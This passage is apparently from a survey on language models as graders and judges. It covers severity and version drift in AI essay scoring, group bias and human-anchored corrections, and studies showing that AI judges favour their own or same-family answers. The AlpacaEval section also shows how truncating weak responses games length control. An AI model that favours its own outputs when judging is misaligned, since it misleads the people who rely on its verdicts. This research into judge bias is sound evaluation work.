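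The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and it remains in force as of December 2026. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency that enforces the law has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency now has more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

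## Twelve essay judges: graders that differ in severity and change between versions

A name swap or a rewritten essay tests one model. The employer or college may switch to another a few months later, and a supplier can change a hosted model without asking its users. Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* measures how much differences between models affect essay marks.

Twelve language models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, has no English results because the provider cut off access partway through. Each model marked each essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The model calls cost about $460.

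### Severity that a correlation misses

ENEM essays get a mark between 0 and 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked them 30 points higher than human raters did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them 189 points lower, so the average essay would get 219 fewer points from Claude than from Llama. Yet the two models' correlations with the human marks were almost the same, at 0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Claude, and all twelve models were between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 200 points from every mark doesn't change the correlation, so a college can't use it to tell how severe a grader is.

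The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and the collection doesn't identify the raters, so the claim that Claude is too harsh is less certain than the 219-point spread, which doesn't depend on the human marks. ASAP allows a better comparison with people because two trained raters marked each essay. Their averages differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders will spread out more than two, but even allowing for that, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

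Severity also depends on the instructions. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the models' order from harshest to most lenient (rank correlation 0.89), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall mark instead of five sub-marks shifted some models' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations on the same essays.

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changed which models agreed best with human raters. Some models swapped places, but the changes were no larger than chance would produce, though the test could have missed small effects. Severity therefore matters most when the mark itself has consequences, as with a pass mark.

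### New versions, new marks

The audit compares five pairs of older and newer models. All five changes in the average ENEM mark were too large to be chance:

| Change of model | Change in average mark |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

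Agreement with human marks changed measurably in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity shifted, which would have made the shifts hard to notice.

All the models ran on one cloud service, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled out such changes by using fixed copies of open-weight models to score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each. An average shift describes the Qwen change fairly well but describes the other two poorly.

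### How severity becomes a group difference

Sunkavalli's audit analyzes differential functioning between the two essay collections. It tests whether each model is equally harsh on the Portuguese and English essays, and five of the 11 models showed a marked difference. The collections differ in language, rubric, genre and human raters, so the cause is unclear. Neither records the writers' backgrounds, so the audit provides no evidence for or against DIF between groups of people.

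Severity alone isn't DIF, because a grader that takes 189 points off every essay still gives equally good essays equal marks. The Rasch model has separate terms for severity and for bias against a group. But severity can lead to a difference between groups.

Suppose the invented college marks essays out of 1,000 and switches from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through the admissions season. Every essay deserves 600, and each version has the same offset as on the ENEM essays (−56 and −189) for every applicant. Applicants with another first language tend to apply later because they are waiting for language-test results:

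| | First language English | Other first language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked by 4.5 | 80 applicants, average 544 | 30 applicants, average 544 |
| Marked by 4.6 | 20 applicants, average 411 | 70 applicants, average 411 |
| Everyone | 517.4 | 450.9 |

At equal quality, the second group scores 66.5 points lower. An auditor who pools the versions will find DIF, and the applicants do lose those marks. But she will be wrong if she names phrasing as the irrelevant component, because neither version penalises phrasing. The loss comes from the date of application, and the college can remove it by marking everyone with the same version.

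Severity can also harm groups unequally when one version marks everybody. Suppose essay quality follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 100 points, and the pass mark is 600:

| | Average quality | Pass with accurate marks | Pass if marks are 50 points too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 750 | 93% | 84% |
| Group 2 | 600 | 50% | 31% |

The same 50 points lower the second group's pass rate by 19 percentage points and the first group's by only nine, because more of the second group's essays lie just above the pass mark. There is still no DIF, since an essay worth 620 fails regardless of who wrote it. But New York's impact ratio would fall from 0.54 to 0.37.

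### Consistency requires one grader

Suk and Lyu's consistency assumption requires a single version of each component. Studies probably often violate such requirements, according to *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025).

For an AI grader, the requirement has to cover the result as well. If one version would give an essay 544 and another would give it 411, "the mark this essay would get with idiomatic phrasing" has no single value. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) makes a related distinction between variation in the treatment, which earlier work on consistency addressed, and variation in the outcome.

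The auditor can solve this by writing the potential mark as Y_g(a_Y, a_Θ), where g is the model version with its prompt, rubric and settings. Random variation between runs is less of a problem, because she can define the potential mark as the average over many runs of the same grader.

Any estimate of separable DIF is then also specific to g. A new version can change how strongly irrelevant features affect a mark, as well as overall severity. Zhang and Yang tested something similar by attaching criticisms of other proposals to sound proposals. Qwen 3.5 lowered its scores by 0.95 points, while Qwen 3.6 lowered them by only 0.30. A phrasing penalty could change just as much between versions, so an auditor should repeat the rewriting experiment after each update and record the version behind every mark. *ROSE* (2026), a system that uses a language model to evaluate database queries, labels each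 score with the model's name and release month.

Consistency also requires that one applicant's components don't affect another's mark. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that this condition fails when researchers measure outcomes with a scoring model trained on the same texts. It could also fail if a college puts several essays into one prompt and the grader compares them.

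### Averaging repeated marks

A grader that gives the same essay 540, 560 and 580 on three runs is somewhat unstable, and averaging the marks reduces the effect of that variation. But if the essay deserves 700, the average of 560 is still 140 points too low.

Averaging repeated marks from one model achieves little in Sunkavalli's data. The variance was 4,048 for differences in severity between models, 3,471 for disagreements about particular essays, 245 for differences in how models marked particular essay topics, and 1,877 for variation between runs. By these figures, a single mark from a randomly chosen model is typically about 98 points away from the mark a large panel of such models would give. Averaging 100 marks from that model would reduce the distance only to about 88 points, because it removes almost all the variation between runs but none of the other three kinds.

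Nine of the twelve models met Sunkavalli's standard for stability with a single mark per essay, and the other three needed two. The models did worse on accuracy. With three marks averaged, the best model came closer to human marks than a second trained rater did on only one of the four ASAP essay sets.

### A fixed set of human-scored essays

To measure severity, the college needs some essays with trustworthy human marks. It has the grader mark the same essays, averages how far the human marks are above or below the grader's, and adds that amount to all the grader's marks. Sunkavalli tested this on ENEM essays, in an analysis added after the original plan. Without correction, the models' typical error was 191 points. A correction based on ten human-scored essays reduced it to 167, and one based on 100 reduced it to 160. A correction that also stretched or compressed the scale reduced it to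 154. Most of the remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays, which no general correction can remove.

The effect on pass decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays in the sample passed under the human marks but failed under Nova Lite's. Correction with 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but the share that passed only under Nova Lite's marks rose from 1% to 16%, so the two still disagreed on about a quarter of the essays. Some of those disagreements are probably due to errors in the human marks, but the rate is too high for a college to rely on the grader alone.

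The same set can reveal a change of version. Because each essay's score under one version is compared with its score under the next, Sunkavalli found that re-marking 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point change in Opus, would take about 100 essays to detect. Correcting each version separately also reduced the false 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to within about 13 points of zero.

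Applicants' average marks can fall because the grader has changed or because this year's essays are weaker. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with a fixed set of human-scored items, on which any shift in scores must come from the grader. In 60 simulated runs with a real change of Gemini version, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the work being graded. Li also warns that a college that checks continuously needs a test designed for repeated testing. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new mark raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

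Smaller offsets take more essays to detect. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, five essays were enough to detect that Llama 3.1 70B graded grammar one point too harshly on a five-point scale. Detecting an average offset of 0.05 points in its overall marks took between 515 and 1,460 essays.

### A bias that differs by group

A general correction can't remove DIF. Suppose a grader takes 100 points off English speakers' essays and 140 off equally good essays by other applicants. If the fixed set contains equal numbers from each group, the average loss is 120 points. Adding 120 to every mark leaves English speakers 20 points too high and the others 20 points too low, so the 40-point gap remains. If 90% of the set is by English speakers, the correction is only 104 points, and the others end up 36 points too low.

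Monitoring the average has the same weakness, because a new version that raises one group's marks by 30 points and lowers the other's by 30 may leave the average unchanged. The college therefore has to include enough essays from both groups and check each group's marks separately.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a real example in which the groups are essay topics. Six models marked 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and their averaged marks had "substantial agreement" with human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66). The models' marks differed between topics with high significance (p = 0.0002), but human marks for the same essays did not differ significantly (p = 0.47), so averaging six models had left an error that varied by topic.

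Arawjo corrected this with 30 randomly chosen human-scored essays per topic, using *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, the method calculates

corrected gap = (gap in the grader's marks) − (difference between the groups in the grader's average error)

The second term comes from the human-scored essays. For the two groups of applicants above, it is 40 points and the corrected gap is zero. In Arawjo's example, the difference between topics was no longer significant after the correction (p = 0.31). Adding the models' marks to the human ones improved precision only modestly. With them, 30 human-scored essays per topic gave about the same precision as 47 would have given alone.

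Finding a group bias takes many more essays than finding a version change, because the auditor has to compare different people's essays. If the typical error is 160 points, as it was on the ENEM essays after correction, the auditor needs about 160 human-scored essays from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50-point bias, and about 1,000 from each group for a 20-point bias.

Once the college knows the bias, it could correct each group separately. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proves that, for models that choose between two answers, giving the correction method explicit group labels can tighten the limit on the remaining bias. But adding 40 points for every applicant with another first language would also reward those whose phrasing the grader never penalised, while those it penalised most would still lose marks. Changing how the grader treats phrasing would be fairer.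 Either way, the corrected marks will keep any bias the human raters have.

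## Language models judging model outputs: self-preference or better answers

Developers often compare language models by having another language model judge their answers, because human judges are slow and expensive. Here the examinees are AI systems, and the group is the family of the model that wrote the answer, such as GPT or Qwen. Judges may favour their own answers, which researchers call *self-preference*, or answers from other models in their family.

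Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. The models tended to prefer their own, and GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those by humans and other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. They suspected that judges favour their own work because they recognise it. Swapping the labels that showed who wrote each summary gave this explanation mixed support, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the false labels on only one of two news datasets.

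A model's preference for its own outputs doesn't prove bias, because those outputs may be better. If GPT-4's summaries deserve to win against Llama 2's 70% of the time, a fair GPT-4 judge should choose its own 70% of the time and a fair Llama 2 judge should choose its own 30% of the time, for a total of 100%. In the summary experiment, the rates at which the two judges chose their own summaries added up to more than 100% for each pair of models, so at least one judge in each pair chose its own more often than it should have.

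Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used the same idea on four families of open-weight models. No judge marked its own answers, only those of another model in its family. The table shows how often each family's answers won, in percent, counting a tie as half a win:

| Family | Wins with own family's judge | Wins with other judges | Raw preference | Corrected preference |
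| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The raw preference compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. It mostly reflects how good each family's answers are (a correlation of 0.95), so it makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair. The corrected preference compares how much support the same family's answers get from different judges, and it is positive for all four families.

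This still doesn't show that the judges are wrong. Qwen's judge may favor the wording of Qwen's answers, share their mistakes, or detect a merit that other judges miss. An auditor has to know which answers are right to tell these explanations apart.

### Correctness in place of ability

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice questions and Python programs, all of which a computer can check. Better models preferred their own answers more often, and mostly with good reason. On MATH500, when exactly one answer was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures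 can be high because its own answer was seldom wrong.

In the decomposition, correctness replaces ability (Θ), and the auditor can observe it without anchor items. The relevant component is whatever makes a family better at the task, such as its mathematical training. The irrelevant component may include wording familiar to the judge, length, and formatting such as headings and lists. Determinism fails because answers from one family vary in all these features, but the auditor can measure these features. Correctness is also coarse, like the TOEFL bands, because one wrong answer may contain a single slip while another uses a hopeless method.

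Suppose a judge from family A compares answers by models A and B to 1,000 questions, and an outside judge does the same. The numbers are invented:

| Who answered correctly | Questions | Judge A picks A | Outside judge picks A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 500 | 300 (60%) | 250 (50%) |
| Only A | 300 | 285 (95%) | 255 (85%) |
| Only B | 100 | 40 (40%) | 15 (15%) |
| Neither | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 (50%) |
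| All questions | 1,000 | 685 (68.5%) | 570 (57%) |

Judge A picks its own family's answers 68.5% of the time, but even the outside judge picks them 57% of the time, because they are right more often. When both answers are correct, judge A picks its own 60% of the time, 10 points above an even split. The most serious errors are in the third row, where it picks a wrong answer over a right one 40% of the time.

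Even that 40% isn't all self-preference. Model A got these questions wrong, so it probably finds them hard to judge as well. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If model A chooses the replacement 34% of the time, only 6 of the 40 points come from the answer being its own.

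In 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline, and about half of the reproduced earlier results lost statistical significance. The effect was larger than average in some of the bigger models. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54.1%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. This figure averages voting probabilities, so it isn't directly comparable with the 86%. The gap for Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points on the multiple-choice questions. Restricting the replacements to answers with the same mistake gave similar but less certain results, which suggests that shared mistakes don't explain the remaining self-preference.

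In this test on news summaries, GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior ones. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 was lenient towards GPT-4, the GPT-4 summaries it rejected would be especially bad, which would push the result below zero.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report the most dramatic figure. Judges decided whether programs would pass 5,685 tests, and Pombal and colleagues calculated

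ratio = (share of its own failures the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures it passes)

GPT-5's ratio was 20, and the next highest was 6. A ratio can be this large even when both rates are small. For example, a model that passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of the others' would have a ratio of 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly.

GPT-5's failures might also have been harder to spot, since models that are better at programming tend to fail on harder problems. In the three difficulty groups where GPT-5 had failures to compare, the ratio was still between 7 and 15. But difficulty here means how often all twelve judges were wrong. If GPT-5 overlooked a bug while writing, it may overlook it again while judging, even if other judges see it. Giving GPT-5 another model's program with the same bug would separate this blind spot from favouritism. On simpler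 checks, such as whether a text contains commas, only two of the twelve judges showed statistically significant self-preference.

### What survives a change of wording

Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. On average, judges assigned each token about twice the probability when the answer came from their own model family. Adding predictability to a regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, whereas controls for length and general similarity of style had hardly changed it. Familiar wording is therefore a plausible irrelevant component of family membership. But an answer can also be predictable because the judge would have given the same answer, so part of the 61% reduction may reflect agreement with the content. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link between predictability and self-preference.

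Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the wording of the answers being judged. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Replacing two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer its own wrong answers. This was probably not mainly because the edits made the explanation worse, since the same edits had less effect when the judge compared two other models' answers. Restyling programs without changing their test results also helped.

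Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase its competitor's explanation, so that both explanations were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, though they had expected it to fall further. Even with similar wording, the judge could still choose the answer it agreed with, which they call *shared belief*.

When the judges wrote new explanations for the competitor's correct option, the three stronger judges became more willing to choose it. This suggests that they favour their own writing even when it supports an answer they had rejected. But a strong model may write a better explanation than its competitor did, and the earlier paraphrases may have weakened the competitor's argument. Rewriting student work carries the same risks.

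Roytburg and colleagues also reran this task with their baseline. Two of the three judges they tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more than their own, so they may have had no self-preference for the synonyms to remove. Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own by 6.5 points.

Shared belief doesn't fit the decomposition well. Like an irrelevant component, it affects the verdict when two answers are equally correct, but no one can change which option an answer defends without changing the answer. Where an answer key exists, giving it to the judge would probably work better than disguising the author.

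### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Developers could raise the resulting win rate by making their models write more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model beat its own standard responses 64.3% of the time when they asked it for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when they asked it to be concise.

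Their correction is a logistic regression:

P(win) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ·tanh((L_m − L_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x]

Here θ_m and θ_b are the strengths of the model and the baseline, and L_m and L_b are the lengths of their responses. The standard deviation of the length difference is s, and φ is how much length helps this model. The tanh function flattens large differences, so extra length counts for less and less. The last term allows for the difficulty of instruction x (γ_x), which can affect the two models differently. To get the length-controlled win rate, the analyst sets the length term to zero and averages over the instructions:

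adjusted win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x]

For example, suppose a model has θ_m − θ_b = −0.4 and φ = 1, and its responses are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the instruction term, its log-odds of winning are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, a win rate of 59%. At equal length, the log-odds are −0.4 and the win rate falls to 40%.

The adjustment narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

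Length is a mediator here, and the adjustment treats every effect that passes through it as irrelevant. That is reasonable when a mathematics answer is longer because it repeats the question, but it is a mistake when medical advice is longer because it warns about a dangerous drug interaction. The concise responses may still have scored lower after adjustment because they left out something useful.

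It is fairer to test whether the judge favors longer responses more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, subtracts people's preference for longer responses from the judge's. This works only if length doesn't mislead the people too. Judges also need different amounts of correction. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) used mixed-effects regressions and found no length bias in one judge, Skywork, but some in the other three.

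Later evaluations use similar regressions to measure self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, includes a term for each judge's strictness, one for each model's answers and one for whether the judge and the model belong to the same family. It found that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

### Too few mistakes to compare

Suk and Lyu's positivity assumption can fail when a strong model makes almost no mistakes. Suppose a strong model answers 495 of 500 questions correctly and a weak one answers 250. An auditor comparing how a judge treats their wrong answers has 250 from the weak model and only five from the strong one. If the judge accepts two of those five, the 95% interval for its acceptance rate runs from 5% to 85%.

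The real studies have this problem too. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess on MATH500 is based on 20 examples, while the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B had 144. In the program tests, GPT-5 had no failures in the easiest of the four difficulty groups, so its ratio there appears as zero, which could be mistaken for no self-preference.

The auditor could collect more mistakes by asking harder questions or sampling many answers to each question. The auditor could also insert errors into correct answers, but a judge may spot an inserted error more easily than a mistake it made itself. Comparing only correct answers avoids the need for more mistakes, but the auditor then can't tell whether the judge would excuse a wrong answer.

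Positivity can also fail for length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length control needs some long and some short responses from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model's responses are always much longer than the baseline's, its performance at equal length has to be extrapolated from the regression. Prompting the model for shorter and longer responses would supply the missing cases.

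Dubois and colleagues found that someone could exploit this gap. They cut GPT-4's weaker responses to a few characters and kept the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The bad responses were then always short, so the regression attributed their losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

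### When judges define quality

Open-ended answers have no key, so the measure of quality has to come from people or from other models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores in a regression much like the standard one for item bias:

judge's score = judge's general level + β·(human score) + γ·(own answer) + λ·(same family) + error

The full version also has a term for each quality being assessed, such as completeness. If γ is 0.25, the judge gives its own answer a quarter of a point more than another model's answer with the same human score. Among nine models, γ was positive for the two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and negative for Llama 3 8B.

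Error in the human scores could produce part of this pattern, as it did with the ten mathematics anchors. When a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer have the same human score, the strong model's is probably slightly better. A judge that detects the difference will seem to favour its own answers if it is a strong model and disfavour them if it is a weak one. That fits the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that also favoured its own answers.

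Self-preference also appears in recent models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Some of this gap arises because the other judges raise their own answers, which pushes the rest down, so the lift compared with a neutral judge would be about 1.07 places.

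Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the effect by only 0.09 places, so these judges favour their own work even without a label. But the rankings don't show which answers were medically right. A model that recommends a treatment in its answer will probably also favour that treatment when judging. The 1.22-place effect therefore combines this agreement about treatment with any preference for familiar wording.

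Other studies use models' scores as the standard of quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treated two answers as equally good if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within 0.25 points out of ten. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own the most. It may underrate its answers, or GPT-5 and Gemini may overrate them, in which case Claude would be right to disfavour them.

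Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline computed from pairs of other models' answers. They say this removes general preferences for length or style, but it doesn't seem to. Either answer in such a pair can serve as the target, so a preference for long answers helps and hurts the target equally often and cancels out of the baseline. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

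On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues treated the majority verdict of five models as the ground truth. GPT-5 scored its own outputs about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict. The bias of a judge on the panel is harder to detect because its verdicts help define the ground truth, much as biased labels hid the bias of a hate-speech classifier.

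Studies disagree on whether AI judges favour models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adjusted for human scores and the views of outside judges, and found that none of three model families got a measurable advantage from its own judges. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured their own family's handling of customer complaints, though GPT-5 did so the least. The tasks and models differ too much between the two studies to say why their results disagree.

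Chen and colleagues note that many open-ended tasks have checkable parts. An auditor could have a doctor mark every drug dose in the medical answers as right or wrong, then test whether judges miss wrong doses more often in answers from their own model family. This would give an outside standard for the doses, though not for tone or thoroughness.
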